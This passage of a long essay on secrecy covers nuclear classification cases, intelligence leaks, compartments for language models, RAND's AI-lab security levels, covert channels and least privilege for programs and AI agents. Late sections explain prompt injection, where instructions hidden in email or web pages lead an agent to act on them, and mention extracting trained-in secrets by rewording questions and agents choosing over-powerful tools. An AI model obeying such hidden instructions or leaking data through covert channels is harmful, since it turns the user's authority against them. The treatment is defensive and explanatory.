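The government argued that the article would do the country irreparable harm, and submitted sworn statements that publication would help nations without the weapon develop it sooner. The magazine replied that nothing in the article was secret. According to Kirkus Reviews, the magazine's lawyers said that the law applied only to someone with "reason to believe" that disclosure would injure the United States, and that a man who had gathered everything from public sources could not have had such a reason.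 In an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, an editorial board member of the journal *Nuclear Fusion* swore that a person with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the principles from widely available information.

Both sides could have been right. Many people may be able to work something out even though few have done so, and an article that publishes the result saves the next country some time. The amount of time saved is what mattered for Ridenour's kind of secret, and a court was poorly placed to estimate it.

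The injunction covered more than the article. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, that he could not give any clue to the article's contents or confirm or deny what other people had published. By then the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries to see what he could find. Such a reporter may find a dozen plausible statements about hydrogen bombs without knowing which are correct, so confirmation from Knoll would have been valuable. But by suing, the government had already revealed that Morland was at least roughly right.

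In September 1979 a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter in which Charles Hansen set out the key principles of the weapon. A day later the Justice Department gave up trying to stop Morland's article. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the article appeared in the November issue. Because the government dropped the suit before the appeals court ruled, no higher court decided whether the government could ban an article assembled from open material.

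It is also uncertain how much of the material was public. A press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, says that Energy Department officials were looking for people who might have leaked classified information, and that sources believed sympathetic laboratory scientists had helped. The scientists Morland interviewed may also have given information away unintentionally, for example by smiling at a wrong guess. Livermore had made its physicists and their supervisors write to each other to prevent this kind of leak. The case is good evidence that a determined amateur could learn the principles without clearance, but weaker evidence that he could have learned them from a library alone.

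In the same year the Department of Energy declassified a one-sentence statement of the principle, with a note that any elaboration would still be classified.

### The keystone principle and the rule for compilations

Officials have two ways of dealing with a secret that people can assemble from open pieces. One, used by the Department of Energy, is to forbid dividing a nuclear weapons secret so that all the parts, including their context, are unclassified. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist calls this the keystone principle and compares the secret to a photograph cut into a jigsaw puzzle. If the photograph is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too, so that people who collect all the others still cannot see the picture.

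The Obama administration's order instead lets officials classify a collection of open items for what it reveals as a whole. The order remains in force, and ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by the director of the office that oversees classification, names it as the source of the current rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* (2026) notes that nuclear weapon information is the main exception because it comes under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy told its classifiers in 2008 to give more thought to classifying compilations because of the volume of data on naval networks and websites.

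Quist wants the keystone principle to apply everywhere, and he uses simple arithmetic to argue that a list of harmless items is itself harmless. Suppose that releasing one Confidential item, the lowest level of secret, does 1 unit of damage, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item does 0 by definition, so a list of unclassified items also does 0, however long it is.

The addition is the weak step in the argument, as the list of failed circuits showed, and secret sharing is a formal counterexample. Quist concedes part of the point in a footnote. If officials weigh the risks of releasing each item against its benefits, the risks of many items may add up while the benefits overlap. Each release can then look worthwhile even when releasing the whole set does not.

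The scale causes problems even for items that are already classified. Quist reckoned that 100 different Confidential items together should count as Secret. An employee cleared only for Confidential information could then read one report containing 60 such items and another containing 50, and hold information above his clearance without breaking a rule. Quist judged the idea sound in theory but probably unworkable.

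Quist makes a stronger point when he asks how many open items make a secret. His puzzle of the 500 missile silos is hypothetical, but real classification guides also failed to specify a number. Under some, an inventory of certain communications security materials became classified when it was "substantially complete", and Quist asks whether that means 75, 95 or 99 per cent. The junior officials who had to apply the phrase had no authority to create new secrets, but they would do so each time they picked a number.

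The Atomic Energy Commission had suggested a solution in a 1959 bulletin. A single shipping record might reveal very little, but a large enough collection revealed how much material a programme was producing, so the commission advised classifying enough records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. For the silos, this would mean keeping some locations secret from the start and leaving people free to list the others. This approach requires estimating how many pieces an adversary can do without, which is difficult when a sample is enough to estimate a total, as it often is with statistics.

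The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead suggests that the completeness of a list may itself be a secret. A list of 500 locations is more useful to an attacker who knows it is complete. No individual entry shows that the list is complete, so an official can protect that fact without pretending that the entries are secret.

Quist's rule covers only lists that a clerk could compile, such as an alphabetical directory of residents. If an expert has selected the reliable items or commented on them, that contribution is new information, and officials can classify it on the usual grounds. Livermore's bibliography fits this description well. Morland's article arguably does too, because its value lay in Morland's judgment about which of many published statements to believe.

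Judges have sometimes found that a detail as small as the order of a list can reveal extra information. In 1978 a federal court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its policy studies, including the unclassified titles, because their date order could show foreign analysts how the government reacted to events. The court did not rule out a later request for the same titles in scrambled order.

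Quist tells officials who are deciding whether an item is safe to release to imagine an expert in the field who knows all the related public information. He is right to worry about this reader, as Groves did when he set his rules for publication. But to follow the instruction properly, an official would have to know the whole open literature and every inference an expert could draw from it, and do the work again whenever someone published something new. Livermore instead hired physicists and waited three years to see what they could work out. A language model trained on a large share of published text is closer to Quist's imaginary reader than most officials are.

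### Courts and the mosaic theory

The two rules conflicted in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, in which a reporter requested resource ratings for all 168 major combat units under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives the public a right to government records but exempts those that are properly classified, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings because the rating of any single unit was open, so 168 people could each ask for one and combine the answers. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early and stopped answering.

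The appeals court reversed the decision in 1982. It relied on sworn statements from three generals that the Army had always regarded the information as classified, and it gave the Army great latitude in interpreting its own regulation. It also accepted that the full set had an "added factor" of sensitivity. Quist finds that part unconvincing. The generals argued that the list would show the Army's combat potential, but he says anyone could deduce this from the individual ratings, so the list adds nothing to them. He is correct, but the Army was afraid that people would make that deduction.

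The compilation rule works only if somebody can control how many pieces one party collects. A single office that answers all the letters can do that, but nobody can do it for material in public libraries. Another appeals court recognized this problem in 1987. It accepted the Pentagon's theory about a classified bulletin of research summaries, but sent the case back to determine how many of the entries were also in a catalogue that libraries held. The Army had classified the individual ratings too, as the keystone principle would have required, rather than relying on monitoring the letters it received.

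Courts call the idea that facts harmless on their own can together reveal a secret the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), judges described modern intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger spying, because analysts fit together thousands of innocuous pieces. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the court had cautioned judges that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view.

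The mosaic theory is plainly true as a description of how people find things out, and the Livermore physicists are a good example. It becomes a problem when an agency uses it to refuse a request, because any document might be a piece of some mosaic. The agency can't be expected to describe the mosaic without giving it away, and the theory implies that a judge who doubts the mosaic exists lacks the information to see it. The legal scholar David Pozen accepts that the theory is basically valid but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong. Quist cites a 1956 Pentagon committee, chaired by Charles Coolidge, which said that the department was attempting "to do the impossible" by classifying collections of open data.

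Galison thinks the difficulty goes deeper than how agencies behave, at least for scientific secrets. Scientific facts depend on one another, so a censor who wants to hide one securely has to hide the facts related to it, then the facts related to those, and eventually whole fields. That is impractical. He estimates that American officials classified about 330 million pages in 2001, several times what all the Harvard libraries added in a year. But if the censor hides only the critical facts, other people can work them out from what remains. The Livermore experiment supports this, though it took three years, which shows that working them out can be slow.

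Officials have sometimes dealt with this by releasing the science and keeping only a narrower fact secret. During the war, Oak Ridge separated uranium partly by an electromagnetic process. The government released the basic physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum in 1946 and the theory of the separation process in 1947. In 1952 it released the engineering designs and performance of single units, on condition that nobody identified them as parts of the Oak Ridge plant. Galison observes that this connection to the plant was by then the main thing still secret.

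## American intelligence agencies after 2001: sharing, leaks and language models

American agencies still apply need-to-know to people they have cleared, much as Groves did. Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances cover material whose release would do damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. Agencies also use compartments to protect much of their most sensitive intelligence, such as intercepted messages, satellite pictures and reports from human agents. Someone with a Top Secret clearance can see the material in a compartment only after officials have separately approved them and they have signed a further agreement.

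To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at least as high as the document's level and admission to every compartment marked on it. If an analyst writes a report from material in two compartments, only people admitted to both can read it, so an extra source that improves a report can also reduce the number of people allowed to read it.

### The 9/11 Commission and the duty to share

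On 11 September 2001, members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The national commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that different agencies had held pieces of information about the hijackers but had not put the pieces together.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked several al-Qaeda suspects to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It knew that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa, and in March it learned that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It put neither man on a watchlist at the time, and the 9/11 Commission found no sign that it told the FBI about the visa. In New York in June 2001, FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, met a CIA analyst and colleagues from FBI headquarters, who showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and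 the flight, but nobody asked him about them and he didn't mention them. He later said that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

The search for the two men began only in late August. They were both on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The Commission thought that detaining them could have derailed the plot. Compartments were only part of the problem, since no secrecy rule stopped the CIA from adding two names to a watchlist. But the New York meeting shows a weakness of need-to-know that more goodwill between the agencies would not have fixed. The agents could not ask for a visa record they had no reason to think existed, and the man who had seen it could not easily tell how much it mattered to their case.

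The Commission wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one, and to accept a duty to make information available to others in government. Under its proposal, agencies would first write each report in a form that many people could read, leaving out how they had obtained the information. Readers could request more detail under the applicable rules, and the system would record who had looked at what.

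### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Agencies found it easier to open their databases than to monitor who was reading them. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010. Her job was to study threats in one part of Iraq, but she could also read a database of cables from American embassies around the world, because the State Department had put it on the Defense Department's Secret-level network as part of the move towards sharing. She copied more than 250,000 cables, along with hundreds of thousands of Army reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks.

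Manning needed many of the Iraq reports for her work but had little need for most of the cables, although by her account a superior had sent the analysts a link to them. After the leaks, the State Department cut the cable database off from the network, and the Defense Department disabled copying to discs and memory sticks on most of the network's computers. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes for detecting insider threats.

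Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. A committee of the House of Representatives later estimated that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, far more than newspapers published. Officials told National Public Radio that many of the documents were in a file-sharing area of the agency's internal network, where analysts could read and discuss them. Snowden's job included moving sensitive files to safer places, so his copying looked like ordinary work, although he didn't need to read the files to move them. The NSA responded by requiring two people for sensitive administrative tasks and announcing that it would cut the number of administrators by 90 per cent. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively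 reduced the number of people with privileged access.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also maintained computer networks. He had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. He posted documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to a chat group on Discord, though his job did not require him to read any of them. Supervisors caught him looking at intelligence more than once and told him to stop, but they did not report everything they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon ordered tighter control of secure rooms and the electronic devices people bring into them.

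The Air Force's inspector general also criticised the "know your why" practice in Teixeira's unit, in which support staff attended intelligence briefings to learn what their work was for. The inspector general judged that the briefings gave them more secret detail than they needed and made colleagues less willing to question why someone was reading a file. Feynman's lecture to the computing group at Los Alamos also aimed to show staff what their work was for. A unit can tell its technicians that their network serves analysts who follow the war in Ukraine and still not show them the analysts' reports.

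Compartments limit what one insider can leak, but they limit what one analyst can notice even more. Suppose an agency has 20 compartments of equal size and admits an analyst to four. She can leak a fifth of the material. But 20 compartments form 190 pairs, and she can compare only six of those pairs, or about 3 per cent. Real agencies do better because they try to keep related subjects together and because analysts talk to each other. In the Mihdhar case, however, the connection was between information held by two different agencies, and nobody had planned for it.

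Snowden and Teixeira, however, were not employed to find connections in the documents they took, so the agencies could have denied them access without making any analyst worse informed. Manning's case is harder, because a rule strict enough to keep her from the cables might also have blocked an analyst in Baghdad who had a good reason to read one about Iran.

### Language models and classified documents

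A language model could read every compartment and find connections that no analyst is in a position to see. This access makes it attractive to an intelligence agency, but also a worse risk than Manning. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, as saying that if an agency feeds a model enough, "it knows too much", and if it doesn't, the model can't do its job. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask an assistant for the real names of all the agency's sources in an Asian country.

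When a model is trained on material from several compartments, what it learns is spread across its weights, so nobody can remove one compartment from its answers when the user changes. Developers can train it to refuse certain questions, but a user who finds the right wording may still extract the contents. Under the rule for documents, the safe course is to treat everything the model writes as though it came from every compartment in its training data. Only the few people in an agency who are admitted to all of those compartments could then use it.

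An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment. This keeps the boundaries but multiplies the cost of training, and each model covers only its own subject. Analysts usually belong to several compartments, so they would want a model trained on their particular combination. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. The agency would need models only for the combinations its staff hold, but it would have to train new ones as people changed jobs and retrain old ones whenever officials moved a document between compartments.

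The companies that German describes sell a cheaper arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents when someone asks a question. The agency keeps its secret documents in libraries outside the model. When the Iraq analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the system searches only the libraries she may use and puts the relevant passages into the model's context. The model then writes an answer, and the system can delete the exchange afterward. If she asks about secret sources in China, the search finds nothing because her libraries have no such documents, and the model can't answer from memory because it never trained on them.

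The system checks the user's permissions during the search, before the model writes anything, so a cleverly worded question can't extract a document that the model never received. The agency can also withdraw someone's access the same day, whereas a model trained on secrets would have to be retrained or retired.

Retrieval also has drawbacks. Staff must convert old files and field notes into a searchable form, and someone must set every document's permissions correctly. Raymond now runs a company that does the conversion, so he has a commercial interest in this solution, as do several others whom German interviewed. The larger drawback is that the assistant cannot use anything its user isn't allowed to see. If the CIA analyst and the FBI agents had each had such an assistant in June 2001, the agents' assistant would have found no visa record and could not have shown them that another library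 held one.

Checking permissions also does little about aggregation. A person might take months to collect every permitted item on a subject, but the assistant can do it in minutes. Manning had permission to open the cables, so a system that checked only permissions would have retrieved them for her. An agency would also need to monitor the pattern of questions.

According to German, the Defense Department's own platform, GenAI.mil, avoided these problems as of April 2026 by handling only unclassified work, although officials wanted AI tools at every level of classification. More than a million people had used the platform by then.

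### RAND's plan for protecting AI laboratories

Some of AI companies' secrets may eventually need the kind of protection that intelligence agencies use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers how a laboratory could protect its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It cites estimates that progress in these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

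A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in a colleague's notes, on a laptop screen and in several people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts the RAND team consulted worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences and spies who recruit them.

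The team sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The first is meant to stop an amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days. The fifth is meant to stop a state that puts about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation over several years. The team says only that the fifth level's defences could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attempts.

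Compartments are the main way of restricting access to information from the second level upwards. The study follows an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

Suppose an employee needs part of a recipe that another team holds. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the first level of security, the company's systems are secure against outsiders, but any employee can still open the recipe. At the second, the employee's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part the employee needs. The third level makes this process formal. Each compartment has a codeword, a member of the other team prepares the summary, and software records the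 transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those teams.

At the fourth level, two people must approve her request, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and a hidden mark on the summary would identify her copy if it leaked. At the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who understand none of the science, and a security officer reviews the summary before staff carry it to her building on a storage device. An intruder who controlled every computer in her compartment would get the summary but not the recipe.

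Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels are burdensome. The first two add little burden and resemble good practice elsewhere in industry. The third noticeably slows work. The fourth restricts foreign travel and remote work, requires staff to report some relationships, and bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. The fifth bars people from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments and may include living quarters on site. Such facilities can take years to build. Experts who wanted strong measures and those who objected to the burden mostly agreed that the threat was real and the burden heavy, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

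The levels are based on these experts' judgments, and nobody has yet tested whether a laboratory organised this way would keep its secrets or how much slower it would work. Dr. Chen's case probably understates the loss, because she already knows that the recipe exists and what to ask about it, whereas a researcher who had never heard of it would not send a request. The RAND team acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

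Many insights are also objective secrets, which other laboratories can discover for themselves. The team calls the time an insight stays valuable its shelf life, and says some insights give an advantage for only weeks. Strict compartments make little sense for these insights unless the laboratory expects to keep making discoveries and expects a thief to want all of them.

AI tools can also undo the compartments, because a coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may show a user something from a compartment they don't belong to. The companies that make language models therefore face the same problem with them as the intelligence agencies, and the remedies are similar. From the second level up, the RAND team recommends controlling which insights a company may use as training data.

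### The NSA and cryptography research

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the request to private talks that began in the summer. The two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

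VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied and paused their work. Unnamed sources in a Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that all three had, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

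In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause, and it approvingly cites an article in which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing research.

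Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) separates two things that the NSA's request combined. She supports withholding details of a weakness while people repair the affected systems, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less research also gives them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have long made the same argument.

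The companies' own statement supports her. The weaknesses had always been in the mathematics, and two laboratories found some separately within months. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The two laboratories may not have found the same weaknesses, but a third with similar models could well find some too.

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal research that hasn't been done. This argument is strongest if the companies cannot protect their findings and foreign laboratories are far behind. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause used up most of the lead. It left defenders less time to learn what they would be facing, though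 it did not bring a foreign discovery any closer.

Secrecy about the findings already made is easier to defend because it has an end date. Organisations can replace the systems that rely on the affected mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Once a system is replaced, the secret will matter much less for new messages, although anyone who has recorded old ones may still be able to read them. Most organisations can also act without knowing the weaknesses. Staff at Oak Ridge needed the physics to store uranium safely, but a bank can switch to a new encryption standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one. It would need to know more only if it couldn't replace everything at once and had to choose what to protect first.

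Limiting the work to cleared staff would exclude many of the people who do it, because American AI companies employ experts from around the world. A Geo News source said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

The government could not warn the public without revealing some information. It advised moving to post-quantum standards, and the companies said those standards are unaffected. A foreign mathematician can infer from these statements that the older systems have weaknesses and that AI models can find them. This reveals far less than a method would, but it may persuade a rival laboratory that the search is worth funding.

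## Least privilege in computer programs and AI agents

Edward Snowden could read the files he moved for the NSA, although he didn't need to read them to move them. Computer engineers had described this kind of mistake almost forty years earlier. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer published five design principles drawn from Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). A year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial with eight principles. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and every user gets only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

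The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted to reduce the number of privileged programs that could interact in unplanned ways, and the number to examine when something went wrong. If salaries change without explanation and only two programs can write to the payroll, an investigator needs to check only those two. They gave military need-to-know as an example of the same principle, since being allowed to read information is a privilege.

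Least privilege depends on some of the other principles. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If it checks an employee's permissions only in the morning, someone dismissed at noon can still open files that afternoon. Fail-safe defaults mean that nobody has access until a rule grants it. Designers quickly notice a missing permission because something stops working, but they may never notice a missing prohibition. Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. Shamir's cheque machine works this way, and so did the NSA's two-person rule after Snowden.

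Even with these principles, it can be hard to tell what access someone has. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever open a certain file. Even if he doesn't have permission to open it, he may be able to change the file's permissions, or change who can change them.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes an airline that lets a booking agent make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply, but doesn't let him print the whole passenger list. This limits how much passenger information he can gather, and means a manager has to consider any police request for the list.

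### How OpenSSH separates privileges

OpenSSH is a free program for logging in to a distant computer over the internet. The part that runs on the distant computer has to accept data from unidentified users. It also has to use the private key that proves the computer's identity, check passwords and open sessions for any user. On Unix, the family of operating systems OpenSSH was written for, these jobs required the powers of the "superuser", who can do almost anything. A single process, or running program, used to handle data from unidentified users while holding those powers, so one programming error could give an attacker control of the machine.

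*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes dividing a program's work between two processes. The monitor keeps the superuser's privileges and starts a child process, which handles all the network traffic and has almost no privileges. The child runs under an otherwise unused identity and can access only an empty, read-only folder instead of the computer's files. It has to send the monitor a request for any privileged operation.

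The child never receives the private key. To prove the computer's identity, it sends the monitor a short digest of the messages exchanged so far and gets back a signature. To check a password, it sends the monitor what the user typed and gets back only whether the login succeeded. The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At first it answers only two kinds of request, for the numbers needed to set up encryption and for the signature, and it answers each only once. If the child sends any request out of order, the monitor shuts down.

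After a successful login, the child needs the user's privileges, but Unix doesn't let an unprivileged process change its identity. So the child passes its working data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with only the user's privileges. The new child still needs the monitor for a few tasks, such as opening a terminal.

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code that ran with and without special privilege, including the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses. About two thirds, 17,589 of 25,980, now ran without it. They had changed about 950 of the program's 44,000 existing lines and added roughly 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767.

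From the line count, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future errors would give an intruder no special privilege. This assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, and they offer it only as a rough calculation. The flaws already found are better evidence. One was an arithmetic error in a function that processes network packets, which let strangers take over a machine without logging in. Another let a logged-in user become superuser. A third was in a compression library from outside the project, so no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Privilege separation would have contained all of them, as well as two more flaws found after the team built it.

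An error in the monitor could still be disastrous, so its designers kept it to about 900 lines and had it check every request strictly. An intruder who controls the child process can also use up the machine's resources, or connect to other computers that trust this one because of its address. But the security gain was large for such a small change, and OpenSSH's developers have since made privilege separation mandatory.

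The design limits knowledge as well as authority. The exposed process can get a signature without having access to the key, so an intruder who takes over that process can't copy the key and impersonate the computer later. This works because the key is a subjective secret, which the process needs to use but not to read.

### The confused deputy

A program under least privilege still has whatever authority its job requires, and someone else may be able to misdirect that authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

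Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. They could name a file where the compiler would write extra output for finding errors. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as his output file. He didn't have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

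Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another appeared. It could refuse to write to the directory, but some users might have good reason to put output there. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify whether it was using its own authority or its user's, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority.

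The compiler's permission was too broad, since it covered a whole directory and the compiler wrote only one file there. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the output file, and the compiler would have overwritten it, because the compiler needed permission to write to that file. No reduction in the compiler's privileges would have prevented this without stopping it from doing its job.

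The compiler went wrong because it received a file's name from one party and permission to use the file from another. Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold its own token for the statistics file, and each customer would hand over a token for the output file. A customer couldn't hand over a token for the billing records because he wouldn't have one. Hardy worked for a company that sold a system built this way, but the argument doesn't depend on his product.

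### The confinement problem

Hardy's compiler was badly designed but not malicious. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers how to handle a program that may be malicious. Suppose someone runs a borrowed tax program on his accounts. The program has to read the figures, but he wants to be sure that it doesn't pass them to the program's owner. If it miscalculates his tax, the wrong answer is evidence of the error, but if it leaks his income, he will probably never know.

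The program could save the figures in a file its owner can read, send them to the owner in a message, or store them until the owner next uses it. Less obviously, it could leak them through the bill, because the owner has to see what the customer owes, and a charge of £10.37 instead of £10.36 can carry information.

Other leaks are harder to spot. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The tax program can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and the owner's program can tell which by trying to write to that file. With two more files to keep the programs in step, this can send any message, one digit at a time. The tax program can also alternate between calculating and using the disk, while the owner's program measures how the machine speeds up and slows down. This signal is noisy, but Lampson points out that suitable coding can get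 the message through reliably if there is any effect on speed at all.

Lampson treated the file trick as a misuse of storage. The operating system can stop it by copying the file whenever another program tries to write to it, so that the owner's program is never refused access. He used the name "covert channels" only for routes that are not intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the machine's speed. His remedy for these is to let the customer determine everything the program feeds into them, for example by making it run at a fixed pace, with pauses and unnecessary disk reads where needed. He admitted that this could be inefficient, and suggested limiting how much a channel can carry as a more efficient alternative. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could prevent leaks through storage and through outputs such as the bill with little overhead, but that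 closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Hiding timing completely would require giving each program a clock that depended only on its own activity, and users could still time the programs with their watches.

Least privilege can remove some channels by denying access to shared files and other programs. But the tax program has to read the accounts and shares the machine with other programs, so some risk remains.

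### What Android developers asked for

Least privilege also assumes that somebody knows what a program needs. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) tested that assumption on Android apps. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, for actions such as using the camera or sending text messages. Developers had to list the permissions their app needed, and users saw the list before installing the app.

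Felt and colleagues worked out which permission each of the phone's functions required, then built a tool that compared the functions an app used with the permissions it requested. They studied 940 apps and found that about a third had unnecessary permissions. Of those apps that the tool could analyse fully, 56 per cent had just one unnecessary permission and 94 per cent had four or fewer. The researchers checked a sample of 40 apps by hand and found that 3 of the tool's 42 warnings were wrong.

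Most developers seem to have tried to follow least privilege. The official documentation listed the permissions needed for 78 functions, but testing found 1,259 functions that needed a permission. Developers guessed from the names of permissions or copied advice from message boards, some of it wrong. Many did not realise that their app didn't need a permission if another app used it on their behalf. Of the apps that requested camera permission unnecessarily, 81 per cent took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which already had permission.

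Some developers may have requested unnecessary permissions on purpose, because an app that later needed a new permission would lose automatic updates. But developers also tend to request too many by mistake. Under the fail-safe default, an app that lacks a permission it needs fails in testing, so its developer notices and corrects the mistake, but nothing fails when the app has a permission it doesn't need.

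### Setting permissions for AI agents

An AI agent reads text from many people and acts with its user's authority, so it can easily become a confused deputy. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The model receives this text in the same context as its user's request, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if its user had typed them.

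Fixed permissions are a poor way to limit an AI agent because its tasks keep changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack on a coding agent that would have failed if the agent's credential had only allowed it to read a single code repository. But the user's next task, fixing a fault in the code, required write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permissions can withhold access that a task needs while granting sensitive access that it doesn't.

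Companies have the same difficulty with staff and usually set permissions by role, because they can't change an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents don't need this compromise. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out several levels at which permissions can apply, and they can be very specific. For an agent that pays invoices, a company could limit which tools it has, when it may use the payment tool, whom it may pay and how much. The company could also remove sensitive details from the records the agent reads, and prevent it from giving a helper agent more authority than the helper's task requires. There is no agreed way to judge such systems. A fair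 test would count the legitimate actions they block and the work they create for users, as well as the attacks they stop.

Letting agents choose their own tools has not worked well so far. Models often use a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after the weaker one has failed temporarily, according to research cited in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Developers can instruct the agent to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level before trying a stronger one, as in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). But the model may not follow the instruction, so most designers put the check outside the model.

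### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool use by an AI agent against written rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model then proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

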